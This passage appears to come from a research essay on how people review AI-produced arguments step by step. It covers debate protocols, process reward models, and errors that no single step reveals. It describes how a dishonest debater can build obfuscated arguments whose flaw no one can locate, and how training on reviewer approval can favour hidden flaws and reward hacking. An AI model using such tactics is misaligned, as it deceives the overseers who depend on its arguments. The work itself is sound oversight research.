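K measures how strongly the final result depends on the individual probabilities. Even if K is 1, the formula calls for about 20 million answers to one question. The constants are probably far larger than necessary, since they were chosen to make a proof work. But the checker has to detect an error of 1 in 600 in the estimate, which no ordinary panel of reviewers could do.

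### Flaws that neither side can find

All of this assumes that the opponent can find the flaw. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates in which people argued about physics problems in front of judges who knew less physics. The team screened the judges because many of the first online recruits were inattentive or reasoned poorly. They also changed the rules to stop several dishonest tactics. For example, to prevent debaters from changing what an ambiguous statement meant, they let the opponent question the debater's teammate, who had seen the debate only up to that statement. With an AI debater, a saved copy could answer these questions, much as in rewinding.

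They found no remedy for obfuscated arguments, their term for arguments with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. A dishonest debater could often build one. Both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows which step contains the error, so the honest debater can say only that each step has a small chance of being the bad one.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a number of 617 digits that is the product of two unknown primes. In a slightly tidied version of their example, a prover claims that the number is prime and offers two subclaims:

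1. It has no prime factor below X.
2. It has no prime factor from X up to its square root.

Together these would prove the claim, because a number that isn't prime always has a prime factor no larger than its square root. Both sides know the claim is false, since fast tests can show that a number has factors without finding them. Exactly one subclaim is therefore false, but if X is well chosen, nobody can tell which. The prover can keep splitting each range in two, and after 20 rounds there are about a million subclaims, only one of them false. An opponent that could always pick the half containing the factor could factor the number, which no known method can do.

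A judge who learns that finding factors is much harder than testing for them might see through this example, but the prover can use the same structure to argue for any false claim F. The prover picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and asserts both A and "if A, then F". F follows validly from these two assertions, but exactly one of them is false, the first if A is false and the second if A is true. The prover can split each assertion again with a new uncertain statement, and exactly one of the final assertions will always be false. A reviewer who judged only whether the inferences were valid would approve all of them.

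In ordinary language, the debater looks for a subclaim that would probably be true if their answer were right and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. They argue that the subclaim is true and that it supports their answer, then repeat the process. Eventually they are either defending something true or have collected enough false assumptions to support almost any conclusion. Barnes and Christiano give several arguments of this kind about physics, including one about icebergs, but no figures on how often such arguments succeed.

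Rejecting every long argument of this kind would also rule out honest ones. When the team wrote out honest arguments for two of the problems, each had around 30 parts when it was less than half complete. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater on a single part, and that is probably too much to expect. Honest and dishonest arguments look almost the same to the judge. In both cases, one debater says that a flaw is unlikely, the other says that there must be one somewhere, and nearly every step that anyone checks is sound.

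The opponent could avoid the problem if both sides wrote out their full arguments and a model trained to imitate a human reviewer read every step. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that a version people can judge may be far too long for an AI system to produce, even when the system's own reasoning is short. Barnes and Christiano conclude that people can rely on an argument only if random checks would be likely to expose a flaw, which is the same condition that sampling started with. The argument must be short enough for those checks to work, or its conclusion must hold unless many steps are flawed.

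### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) changes the rules so that the opponent no longer has to find the flaw. The prover still divides its claim into subclaims, but the opponent, now the estimator, gives each one a probability of being true. The prover then has to pick a subclaim and argue that its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

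An obfuscated argument might have 100 subclaims, one of them false. An estimator that can't find the false one gives each a 99% chance of being true. The prover can win only by showing that one of these estimates is wrong, but it has no better estimate to offer because it doesn't know where the flaw is either. The conclusion has only a 37% chance of being true if it needs all 100 subclaims and the doubts are independent. The prover therefore gains nothing by hiding the flaw from itself as well as from its opponent.

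An unfair estimator could use the same move against a sound argument. It could give 99% to each of 100 true subclaims, and the prover would have to convince a judge that one of them deserves 100%. People can't reliably judge such a small difference. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore have to assume that a true claim has a stable argument, meaning one whose conclusion does not change when the probabilities of its subclaims change slightly. Buhl and colleagues note that the procedure gives no answer when this assumption fails. It would not accept false claims, but it would be of little use if many true claims had only unstable arguments.

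There seems to be no published experiment with prover-estimator debate, but *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a theoretical successor. The opponent can either show that the prover's conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the subclaims, in which case the prover loses, or choose a subclaim at random for further debate. The new guarantee holds for each question, rather than on average over many questions as before. The opponent can also follow a fixed recipe, whereas its winning strategy in the older method could depend on the prover's in complicated ways.

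Their example is a claim that most published papers in a field support some assumption. Suppose the prover says that two-thirds of them do, when in fact no more than half do. The prover must then be lying about at least a sixth of all the papers, which is a quarter of those it counts as support. Each random check of a supporting paper therefore has at least a one-in-four chance of exposing a lie. The same calculation for other shares shows how quickly the advantage disappears:

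| Share of papers that the prover counts as support | Chance that one check exposes a lie, at least | Checks for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 44% | 6 |
| 67% | 25% | 11 |
| 60% | 17% | 17 |
| 51% | 2% | 152 |

If the prover says that 50 of 99 papers support the assumption, a single false entry can overturn the majority, and the opponent would have to check all 50 to find it. A prover that makes this claim loses under the new rules. Li and colleagues think this is reasonable, because people should be suspicious of any argument that relies on fuzzy judgments and fails if one of them is wrong. A deductive chain of 50 prose steps is an argument of this kind.

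The opponent's chance of catching a lie shrinks with every level of subclaims. If the chance is at least 1/ρ at each of d levels, one debate exposes a lie with probability at least 1/ρ^d. If ρ is 4 and there are five levels, that minimum is 1 in 1,024, so a 95% chance of exposing the lie takes about 3,070 debates, each ending in one human judgment. A complete review would take about 9.5 billion judgments if each claim splits into 99 subclaims, while a single judgment is enough when the opponent knows where the flaw is.

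Li and colleagues also prove that no other procedure can do fundamentally better if it treats human judgment only as an oracle. When the best available way of dividing a claim has sensitivity ρ at each of d levels, finding a flawed subclaim takes on the order of ρ^d questions. To ask fewer questions, researchers would have to use what they know about how people judge, for example that someone who accepts one step will usually accept another like it.

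## Errors that no single step shows

Sampling and debate both help people find a flawed step, but honest and careful reviewers can still approve every step of an argument with a false conclusion. If every premise were true, every step deductively valid and every word constant in meaning, the conclusion would have to be true. At least one of these conditions must have failed in a way that the step itself does not reveal. The evidence may be in another step, in a source that the argument quotes, or in a fact that it leaves out.

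### A missing case, explanation or piece of evidence

Line 3 of the valve argument, that the controller detects excess pressure within 2 seconds, depends on every sensor reading succeeding. If one reading fails, detection can take 4 seconds, which is still within the argument's 7-second margin. If the sensor has jammed at a normal value, the controller never detects the excess pressure and the valve stays open. None of the five lines covers a broken sensor, so a reviewer who assumes that every part works has no reason to object. Ought's judges and the participants in Park and colleagues' study often overlooked missing support, even in short texts.

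An argument can also omit rival explanations and contrary evidence. Suppose the argument also cites a test in which the pressure stopped rising after 3 seconds, and concludes that the valve had closed by then. The pressure may have stopped rising because an operator switched off the pump, and the valve may have taken 12 seconds to close in five other tests. A reviewer who sees only this step cannot learn about the pump or the other tests.

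An author can turn some omissions into checkable steps by listing the cases and adding a step that claims there are no others, as with FaithSieve's case splits. Here the cases might be a correct reading, a wrong reading and no reading. The reviewer of the added step has to look for a missing case, which the reviewer of line 3 had no particular reason to do. This list omits a correct reading that arrives late.

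Software can confirm that a list of cases is complete if it has the form "the sensor works properly or it does not". But the second case covers everything from a cut cable to a frozen pipe, so the author has to divide it further to show what the controller will do. No check of the argument's logic can guarantee that this further list is complete, because that depends on what engineers know about sensors. Case lists also grow quickly. If the sensor, controller and valve can each be in three states, there are 27 combinations to cover.

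Looking for rival explanations and contrary evidence is harder to organise because the search has no natural end. Reviewers can ask an expert who has not read the argument to list what could go wrong and what evidence should exist, then compare that list with the argument. The expert needs to know the whole system and may still overlook a case that the author also overlooked.

### Context that cancels the support

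Suppose an argument includes the claim that a drug speeds recovery, and supports it with a quotation from a trial report: "patients on the drug recovered two days sooner". According to the next page of the report, the difference disappeared once the researchers excluded a clinic that had recorded the wrong dates. The quotation is accurate and supports the claim, so the step passes both the mechanical check and the human one, even though anyone who read the full report would reject it.

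The refutation is in the source, so giving reviewers the whole source would expose it. But if 50 steps each quote a different ten-page report, reviewers have 500 pages to read instead of 50 sentences. They read less if someone with access to the source picks out opposing passages, as Ought did, but sometimes no short passage is enough to show the error.

The fact that cancels a step's conclusion can also appear elsewhere in the same argument. Step 12 may use the valve's closing time at full supply pressure, while step 40 mentions that the plant runs at half pressure. Each reviewer sees only one of these facts. Software could detect the conflict, but only if someone had formalised both steps and the rule that connects supply pressure with closing time.

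### Words that change meaning

Suppose the manual counts a valve as closed once the flow has fallen below 5% of its maximum. A longer version of the valve argument might contain these two claims:

- The valve is closed within 3 seconds.
- Once the valve is closed, no more gas enters the tank, so the pressure stops rising.

The first claim is true in the manual's sense of "closed", and the second is true if "closed" means completely shut. Neither reviewer has made a mistake, but the claims do not establish that the pressure stops rising after 3 seconds. Logicians call this equivocation. It is easy to spot in the Desert Bank example, where the conclusion is absurd, but much harder when the two meanings are close and the conclusion is plausible.

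A glossary attached to each step would help, provided the author realised that "closed" needed a definition. A stricter method gives the word a new label in each step, such as closed-1 and closed-2, and requires an extra step wherever the argument treats two labels as equivalent. The reviewer of that extra step would have to ask whether a valve that still lets through 4% of its flow is completely shut. This turns Rushby's check that a word keeps the same meaning into a question one person can judge. However, if each step in a 50-step argument uses two earlier results, there are 100 links to compare. A proof assistant makes a formal term keep a single definition, but the formal statement can still differ in meaning from the English one.

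### Steps that new information can defeat

An inference is defeasible if new information can force someone to give up the conclusion but not the premises. Pollock, in *Defeasible Reasoning*, gives the example of someone who has seen many swans, all white, and concludes that all swans are white. If they then see a black swan in Australia, they have to withdraw the conclusion, even though the swans they saw earlier were white.

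A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the opposite conclusion. If Herbert, an ornithologist, reports that not all swans are white, his report rebuts the argument that all swans are white because the observed ones are. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the premises support the conclusion. If Simon, who is reliable, then says that Herbert is incompetent, Herbert's report no longer justifies believing that some swans aren't white, even though he did make the report and may be right.

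Suppose a valve closed within 1 second in each of its last 200 tests, and an argument concludes that it will do so next time. This step is reasonable, but either a rebutting or an undercutting defeater can defeat it. A technician who timed the valve at 9 seconds yesterday has a rebutting defeater. An undercutting defeater might be that the timer in those tests started only once the valve was already moving. This removes the argument's support without suggesting that the valve is slow, so a reviewer who asks only whether the conclusion is plausible will probably not look for it.

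Even steps that look too simple to question can be defeasible. In another of Pollock's examples, someone standing between two clock towers sees 2:45 on one, turns round, sees the same time on the other and reports that the clocks agree. They are assuming that the first clock did not change much while they turned. An engineer who applies the manual's figure to a valve installed ten years ago makes a much riskier assumption of the same kind.

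One remedy is to record what information the reviewer had and which discoveries would reverse the approval, and to review the step again if any of those discoveries occurs. Somebody has to keep watching for them, so the approval stays provisional. The record must also keep defeated steps, because new information can restore them. For example, if Herbert's report was the only objection to the conclusion about white swans, Simon's remark about Herbert reinstates that conclusion.

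### Calculating what survives

When objections have objections of their own, software can work out which conclusions still stand. The standard method comes from Dung's *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (1995). It ignores the content of the arguments and uses only a record of which ones attack which. A set of arguments defends an argument if it attacks every one of that argument's attackers. The most cautious result is the grounded extension. For a finite set of arguments, the software finds it by starting with those that nothing attacks, adding every argument they defend, and repeating until there is nothing to add.

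Take three arguments about the valve:

- A: The valve closes within 3 seconds, because the controller reads the sensor every 2 seconds and the valve takes 1 second.
- B: This is unsafe to assume, because a reading can fail and delay detection by 2 seconds.
- C: A failed reading causes no delay, because a second sensor supplies the missing value at once.

B attacks A, and C attacks B. If F(S) stands for the arguments that a set S defends, the calculation is F(∅) = {C}, then F({C}) = {A, C}, then F({A, C}) = {A, C}, where it stops. The result changes with the record:

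| Arguments in the record | Arguments that survive |
|---|---|
| A | A |
| A and B | B |
| A, B and C | A and C |

A survives in the first row, where nobody has thought about failed readings, and in the last, where someone has raised the problem and someone else has answered it. The calculation gives the same result in both cases because Dung's definitions apply to an "arbitrary but fixed" set of arguments, which leaves out any objection that nobody has raised. A verdict should therefore come with a list of the objections people considered and an account of how hard they looked for others, a search that, again, has no natural end.

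Some conflicts also have no winner. Nixon was a Quaker, which suggests that he was a pacifist, and a Republican, which suggests that he was not. Each argument attacks the other, so the grounded extension is empty. Dung also defines preferred extensions, the largest sets that contain no internal conflict and defend all their members. This example has two, one for each view of Nixon. The grounded extension seems the better choice for a safety claim, since otherwise the claim could pass merely because it can be defended in one consistent way.

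Bąba and Chudziak propose a solver stage, not yet built, that would use the grounded extension to flag any argument whose own main claim comes out defeated or undecided. This works only if the record of attacks is correct. When they tested a model as a reviewer, it wrongly objected to 13.8% of the correct graphs that contained exceptions and 5.6% of those that did not. In some of these cases, it mistook a premise that blocks an argument for one that supports it.

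### Errors that appear after their origin

Reviewers may also notice that something is wrong but blame the wrong step. *SIRCA* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an AI agent that assumes at step 5 that a parameter is 40, without opening the configuration file. It continues the calculation with 40 at step 12 and gives the user a wrong result at step 20. The user then points out that the file specifies 42. A reviewer who saw only step 12, with 40 among its premises, would be right to approve it. If the agent had stated the value at step 5 without mentioning that it had not looked it up, a reviewer without the file would probably have approved that step too.

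Blaming the wrong step matters most when the author repairs the argument. If reviewers reject step 20 and then review only the lines that change, step 5 stays approved, and any other calculation that uses 40 stays wrong.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, describe a system of model calls, called PRO, that looks for the first wrong step. It makes two checks on each step:

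- The incoming check asks whether the problem and the earlier steps support this step.
- The outgoing check asks whether this step is a valid basis for the next one.

If a step passes the first check but fails the second, PRO splits it and the next step into smaller pieces and checks again. Once it finds a persistent inconsistency, it lists up to five possible origins, including the place where the inconsistency appeared. It then rewrites each candidate to see whether that removes the problem, and a final model call picks the most likely one.

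A person who reviews single steps makes only the incoming check. Wang and colleagues prove that no rule based on incoming verdicts alone can always find the first place where either check fails, because two arguments can have identical incoming verdicts even though only one of them fails an outgoing check. But a failed outgoing check isn't necessarily an error, so the theorem is less relevant to finding errors than it may seem. For example, line 1 of the valve argument, which is about the sensor, doesn't support line 2, which is about the valve, and it doesn't need to.

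The experiments are more informative. They used 400 solutions to school mathematics problems, in which people had marked the first error, and 450 medical arguments, half of which had a planted error. The table shows results averaged over four models, all now dated. GoV is an earlier system that makes only incoming checks.

| Method | Mathematics: first error found | Mathematics: sound solutions accepted | Medicine: first error found | Medicine: sound arguments accepted |
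|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass over the whole argument | 65% | 91% | 25% | 78% |
| GoV | 72% | 95% | 26% | 77% |
| PRO | 74% | 93% | 37% | 70% |

In mathematics, PRO did little better than GoV. In medicine, it found the error's origin considerably more often, but it also rejected more sound arguments and still missed the origin in nearly two-thirds of the flawed arguments. Distance made the task harder for both systems. On arithmetic problems, GoV's score fell from 99% on the smallest to 47% on the largest, and PRO's fell from 98% to 57%.

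In one of the medical arguments, about a boy with type 1 diabetes, the planted error is an unsupported causal claim in step 2. Steps 3 and 4 correctly describe genes and immune cells involved in the disease, but step 5 refers to "furosemide-producing beta cells", although beta cells produce insulin. GoV flagged step 5 as the error, and PRO flagged step 2. It is unclear how the first mistake led to the second, so the argument may contain two separate errors instead of one that spread.

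SIRCA works backwards from a complaint, labelling earlier steps by whether they introduced the error, passed it on or only displayed it. It can also identify a missing action as the cause, such as not opening a file. Averaged across five models, it found the exact origin in 44% of 126 short agent runs and 27% of 58 longer ones. The more capable models were not clearly better. On 50 runs from telecommunications work, where users had complained about specific problems, it found at least one true origin in 47% of cases, but only about a fifth of the steps it identified as origins were correct. Agent runs contain actions as well as inferences, so these figures may not apply exactly to written arguments.

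Researchers also differ over how to define the origin of an error. *HPFA* (2026) defines it as the earliest step whose replacement could lead to a successful outcome. Taken literally, this definition could pick out a correct step if a different correct step would have led the model to a better method. A reviewer needs to know which step is wrong, and that may not be the most useful one to change.

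People can trace errors too, if they can see which steps depend on which. In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) asked nine experienced users to find errors in a model's reasoning, and four had trouble connecting premises to conclusions. The team built a tool that diagrams these connections, so a person can trace a suspicious step back to its premises. A model identifies the premises, using a method that found 90% of them in an earlier study. If each link has an independent 90% chance of being in the diagram, a trail of five links is complete only 59% of the time.

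### What reading the whole adds

Someone who reads the whole argument can compare distant steps and also ask what the argument would need to contain. Weber and Mejia-Ramos (2011), in *Why and how mathematicians read proofs*, interviewed nine successful mathematicians about reading published proofs. All nine thought that understanding a proof involved more than knowing how each step followed from earlier ones. One said he first considered what the author would have to show, then found the main idea and checked whether it would work. If it did, he expected most of the details to work too. A reader who begins this way has some chance of noticing a missing case, because they already have an idea of what the argument should cover.

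Weber and Mejia-Ramos call this "zooming out", as opposed to zooming in on a doubtful line. They think it explains how someone can be more than 90% confident in a theorem while giving its published proof only a 50% chance of being free of errors. A method can be sound even when some details are wrong, and they believe mathematicians are better at judging methods than details. In *Understanding in Mathematics*, Hamami and Morris (2023) make the related philosophical claim that understanding a proof means reconstructing the plan behind it.

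For *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review*, Greiffenhagen (2024) interviewed 95 people, nearly all of them journal editors, and collected about 100 technical reports by referees. Many of the editors said they don't referee papers line by line because they would lose sight of the whole. They look for the main structure of the argument and the places where the difficulty must lie. One opens a 70-page paper at page 37 if the hard part has to be there. They become suspicious when a technique seems too weak for the result or when the level of detail suddenly drops. A reviewer who saw only one step would miss both signs.

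These are accounts of what mathematicians think they do. In a follow-up survey, Mejía-Ramos and Weber (2014) found that mathematicians largely agreed with the nine, and 92% said that they often skim a proof for its main ideas before reading it line by line. Inglis and Alcock (2018), in *Watching Mathematicians Read Mathematics*, tracked the eye movements of ten mathematicians reading research papers in their own fields. None skimmed first, in the sense of reaching the last third of the paper during the first third of the reading time. The participants were reading to write a summary, not to check correctness, and they may have considered the whole session, which lasted up to an hour, to be skimming. Still, the result is a reason to be cautious about basing a review procedure on experts' descriptions of their own reading.

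Having one person read the whole argument is useful even when no reviewer skims. If fifty reviewers each read one step, together they can cover every word without any of them seeing that "closed" has different meanings in different steps, or that steps 12 and 40 assume different pressures. Someone who reads every step at least has a chance to notice these errors.

However, this gives up much of the saving. The people Greiffenhagen interviewed spend eight to ten hours on an average paper, and one remembered six weeks in which he did nothing else. Checking is so much work that editors usually ask for only one report. If no individual can follow an argument from beginning to end, there may be no suitable reader for it.

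People who read an argument as a whole also miss errors in individual steps. One referee in the study read the first part of a paper carefully and "simply believed the second part because it was very plausible". Nick Katz listened to Andrew Wiles lecture on his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem without noticing a fundamental flaw. The flaw came to light later, when Katz was refereeing the proof and frequently sending Wiles questions about points he did not follow. According to Greiffenhagen, peer review very rarely reveals serious mistakes, and mathematicians typically discover them when they try to use the result or prove it another way.

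To save effort, one person could read only the top level of an argument structured in Lamport's style while others review the steps below. That person could notice a missing case or a plan that cannot work, but would not see a word change meaning in the lower steps. If the author left out five tests in which the valve was slow, even someone who read every line would have to look outside the argument to find them.

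## When models are trained or selected on step verdicts

Developers can also use step verdicts to choose among many arguments a model has written, or to train the model to write arguments that get better verdicts. Either way, people see the arguments that passed earlier checks, and the errors in those arguments are not a representative sample of the errors the model makes.

### Learning from labelled steps

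Process supervision means training a model on verdicts about its reasoning steps, not only its final answer. People label steps as right or wrong, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their labels. Developers can then generate many solutions and keep the one the reward model scores highest, or train the first model to produce solutions that score higher.

The best-known example is OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2024). Its dataset, PRM800K, contains about 800,000 labels on the steps of 75,000 solutions to mathematics problems. A version of GPT-4 wrote the solutions. The labellers knew the right final answer but had no reference solution, and in the main phase they stopped at the first bad step. To qualify, they only had to agree with the researchers on 75% of test questions.

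The reward model multiplied its estimates for the single steps to get a score for the whole solution. The team then generated 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems from the MATH benchmark and compared three ways of choosing one:

| Solution chosen | Problems with the right final answer |
|---|---|
| Highest score from the reward model trained on steps | 78.2% |
| Highest score from a reward model trained on final answers | 72.4% |
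| Any solution with the most common answer | 69.6% |

The two reward models had different training data, so the table alone does not show that step labels are better. But step labels also did better in a smaller experiment with matched data, where the large reward model supplied the labels instead of people. Neither experiment shows how many of the chosen solutions were sound, because the team graded only the final answers. The team also did not train the model that wrote the solutions, so that model had no chance to learn the reward model's weaknesses.

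Labellers spent most of their effort on solutions that the current reward model rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer. Such a solution must contain a step that the reward model scored incorrectly. Lightman and colleagues estimated that this choice made each label about 2.6 times as useful. However, selecting these solutions requires an answer key, which doesn't exist for a safety argument or a new theorem.

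### Labels without people

Labelling steps by hand is slow and expensive, and by 2026 researchers had several substitutes. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey of training methods, includes many of them.

| Source of the labels | Method | Typical weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Trial continuations | A model finishes the solution several times from a given step, and the label is the share of attempts that reach the known answer | A wrong step scores well if the model recovers from it or gets lucky |
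| Final answers | The reward model works out step scores from whether whole solutions were right | Right answers with bad reasoning teach it to approve bad steps |
| Repeated model checks | A model checks each step many times, and software combines the verdicts | The model may make the same mistake every time |
| Formal tools | A reward model learns from the results of formal verification | The formal version may not mean what the step means |

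*ScalePRM* (2025) describes the repeated checks, which need no answer key, and *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) mentions the work with formal tools. The second paper also warns that any learned reward model that judges steps can be gamed, just like one that judges whole answers. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) describes training with neither step labels nor known answers.

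Methods that start from final answers have a serious problem, because a right answer is weak evidence that the steps are sound. In *Right Is Not Enough* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), mathematics graduate students examined solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models trained by rewarding right final answers. The models answered 117 of 146 competition problems correctly (80.1%), but their reasoning was sound on only 58 (39.7%). On problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, they got 13 right answers but produced no sound solutions. Common faults included guessing a general rule from a few examples. Labeling steps by the final answer would therefore have marked many bad steps as good. The study had no comparison group trained on steps, so it does not prove that the training caused the faults, and both models are now old.

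DeepSeek itself moved away from scoring final answers. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) had experts score whole proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (minor errors or omissions) or 0 (fatally flawed). They then trained a verifier model to list a proof's problems and predict its score. The verifier could earn full reward by giving a bad proof the right score but inventing the problems, so the team trained another model to check whether the problems were real.

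In the last two rounds of training, models did all the labelling:

1. The verifier analyses a new proof many times.
2. The checking model examines every analysis that reports a problem, and a majority of several attempts decides whether the analysis is right.
3. If enough of the analyses with the lowest score hold up, the proof gets that score. If no reported problem holds up, it gets a 1. The team discards the remaining proofs or sends them to experts.

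Shao and colleagues report that these labels agreed well with experts' judgments. The finished model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition problems, on which the best human score was 90. Experts marked its proofs, so that result does not depend on the verifier. Still, if every analysis misses a proof's flaw, the procedure gives the proof a perfect score, and the verifier learns from that label to accept similar flaws.

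### The errors that survive

Suppose a model writes 1,000 arguments, of which 600 are sound, 380 have an obvious flaw and 20 have a hidden one. Reviewers accept 80% of the sound arguments, 5% of those with an obvious flaw and 90% of those with a hidden flaw. They therefore accept 480 sound arguments, 19 with an obvious flaw and 18 with a hidden one.

The review has cut the share of flawed arguments from 40% to about 7%, but hidden flaws have gone from 5% of all flaws to almost half. The reviewers caught 91% of the flawed arguments the first time. If they reviewed the accepted arguments again, with the same chance of catching each kind of flaw, they would catch only 54% of the flawed ones that remain. A detection rate measured on ordinary arguments is therefore too high for arguments that have already passed a similar review.

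Now suppose that training makes the model write arguments in the same proportions as the accepted ones, and that the cycle repeats:

| Rounds of review and training | Accepted arguments with an obvious flaw | Accepted arguments with a hidden flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7% | 3.5% |
| 2 | 0.2% | 4.0% |
| 10 | Almost none | 9.8% |
| 20 | Almost none | 26% |

The arguments get better for two rounds and then slowly get worse, while the reviewers find little to object to. The decline happens because reviewers accept arguments with hidden flaws more often than sound ones. This is plausible because a sound argument has to go through the difficult steps, where false alarms are likely, while a flawed one can avoid them. If the reviewers accepted 95% of sound arguments instead of 80%, the hidden flaws would gradually disappear. Fewer false alarms would therefore make the accepted arguments more reliable,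 as well as saving some good ones from rejection.

Something similar seems to happen in practice. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) describes a system in which one copy of a model writes proofs and another grades them. The first keeps revising in response to the criticism, and can end up with a flawed proof that the grader rates as largely or completely correct. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) deliberately use repeated self-criticism to produce convincing wrong proofs as test material. The 20 models they tested as graders still had considerable room for improvement.

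In a simple experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a model has to carry out a series of replacements, but the program that rewards it checks only the last pair of symbols in the answer. An answer that is right only there gets the same reward as one that is right throughout, so the reward does not favor the correct answer. Information about the rest of the answer enters the training only through separate audits. The equivalent for human review would be to have experts examine some of the accepted arguments in full, using a different method from the one that accepted them.

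Developers can also look for weaknesses before training. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) predicts which of a model judge's known flaws training will exploit, so that developers can reject a bad judge. Doing the same for human reviewers would require data on which bad steps people accept most readily, which the few studies of how accurately people judge steps don't provide.

### Why AI mistakes may be harder to spot

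Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, worry about what this would do to AI safety research. Some developers hope that AI agents will do more and more of that research, including the work of showing that the next model is safe. Bowkis and colleagues, of the UK's AI Security Institute, argue that the result could be a convincing but badly wrong safety assessment even if no agent is trying to mislead anyone. They give four reasons why reviewers may find an agent's mistakes harder to spot than a human researcher's:

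- Training on human approval removes the mistakes that people notice and leaves those that they don't.
- Agents make mistakes that a person would not make, so reviewers do not think of looking for them. An agent that tests whether a model is scheming might put the word "scheming" in the name of the test file, where the model can read it.
- Some of the arguments may rely on concepts that people cannot follow.
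- Agents with the same training tend to make the same mistakes, so ten studies may be worth little more than one.

The last reason is a particular problem for step-level review. Suppose that ten studies each find a model safe, and all ten rely on the same theory of how such models behave. Reviewers can approve each study on its own, with its uncertainty correctly stated. But if the next step treats the ten results as independent, the conclusion will look far more certain than it is. The reviewer of that step would have to know what the studies have in common, and possibly nobody knows all of it.

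These are predictions rather than measurements, and Bowkis and colleagues say only that reviewed AI research could contain more errors than comparable human research. The point about approval needs the fewest assumptions. Peer review puts some of the same pressure on human authors, but they don't write a thousand versions of a paper and submit the one that referees find hardest to fault. Bowkis and colleagues also think that dividing a question into parts is still worthwhile as long as each part is easier to judge than the whole, though they consider how often this is true in safety research an open question.

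### Errors that repetition leaves in place

A reviewer's error is random if the same person on a second attempt, or a different person, would probably get the step right. It is systematic if people tend to get that step wrong. If 70% of people would give the same verdict on a step, the majority of 21 independent reviewers will give that verdict 97% of the time, whether it is right or wrong. Adding reviewers makes the majority verdict more predictable, but no one can tell from the votes alone whether it is correct.

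Bowkis and colleagues list practical remedies, such as choosing and training reviewers carefully, pointing them to the most important decisions, and structuring their deliberations. They expect these to help but not to be enough, because human judgment has limits that no procedure removes.

Another approach is to design the procedure to tolerate some systematic errors. It assumes that people are wrong about at most a fraction ε of all questions, and that nobody knows which ones. In a debate, the opponent may then overrule the human answer to any question, as long as its objections cover no more than that fraction. The prover wins only if its argument survives every permitted set of objections.

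The checker uses rewinding to stop the opponent from changing its position mid-debate. It queries a saved copy of the opponent on whether it would overrule a given answer. The checker also tests the copy on a random sample of questions to make sure it doesn't object too often. One difficulty is that the copy must work out which answers it would reject before it has seen where the debate will go.

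The choice of questions over which the fraction is measured also matters a great deal. If people get 1% of a million ordinary questions wrong, the opponent is allowed to overrule 10,000 answers, which could be enough to cover every step of a sound 50-step argument and many alternatives to it. Without this rule, the danger is instead that a trained prover may steer the debate towards strange questions that are rare in ordinary life, most of which could be among the 1% that people get wrong.

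The alternative is to count only the questions that come up in actual debates. That closes the loophole, but people's error rate on those questions is harder to guess. Researchers could estimate it by giving some of the questions to larger teams of experts with more time, although this reveals only the errors that such teams avoid. They could also raise ε until the procedure stops accepting useful arguments, and then lower it slightly. That would give roughly the highest error rate the procedure can allow for while still accepting useful arguments, but people's real error rate may be higher.

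Like spot-checking, this approach does not suit deductive chains, because a single objection defeats them.

### Arguing for both sides

Developers can discover that a set of review rules is too weak without knowing the right answer to any question. They ask a prover for the best argument it can build for a claim and the best it can build for the opposite claim. If reviewers approve both, at least one approval is a false pass. If they approve both arguments for 12 out of 100 claims, they have made at least 12 false passes, even if nobody can tell which of the 24 arguments are bad.

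Step-level review suits this test because reviewers who do not know which conclusion an argument supports cannot favour the side they already believe. But a thorough search would need far more judgments than people can supply, so a model would have to predict most of the verdicts, with people checking a sample. The prover might then succeed by exploiting errors in the predictions instead of errors by the reviewers.

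When the rules fail the test, developers can tighten them and try again. They might forbid ambiguous terms, allow only a few fixed forms of argument, or give more weight to reviewers who seldom approve both sides. Stricter rules also exclude sound arguments. Rules strict enough to pass may allow arguments about mathematics and computer programs but little else.

Passing the test does not prove that the rules are right. Rules that reject every argument pass it, and so do rules written to favour one conclusion. Reviewers can also share a mistake that favours only one side. In the valve argument, a prover can use the wrong manual to argue that the valve closes within 10 seconds of the pressure passing its limit, when it can take 11. If no document gives the installed valve's true closing time, the prover may be unable to argue for the opposite claim. The reviewers would then approve only the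 argument with the false conclusion.

The test also assumes that the prover puts equal effort into both sides. If it puts little effort into one, the rules will look stronger than they are. Developers can include claims whose answers they already know, which should expose some one-sided rules and some cases of uneven effort, at least on the subjects those claims cover.

Reviewers may approve arguments on both sides of a claim even when their rules are good, because there can be good evidence both for and against it, as with the arguments about whether Nixon was a pacifist. The test is fair only if reviewers decide whether an argument *establishes* its conclusion, not merely whether it supports it.

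### Whether the argument explains the answer

The argument that human reviewers check may not be the reasoning that led the model to its answer. This makes no difference for a mathematical proof, because if every step follows, the theorem is true even if the model guessed it first and found the proof afterwards.

Checking an argument's steps is not enough when the claim is about the model itself. Suppose an AI system recommends a supplier and says it chose that supplier for having the lowest price. Reviewers can confirm the prices and agree that they justify the choice. But the system may have chosen the supplier for another reason, for instance because it came first in a list, and would then choose badly when the first supplier listed was expensive. Reviewers cannot rule this out by checking the stated steps, because those steps cover only the prices and not what caused the system's choice.

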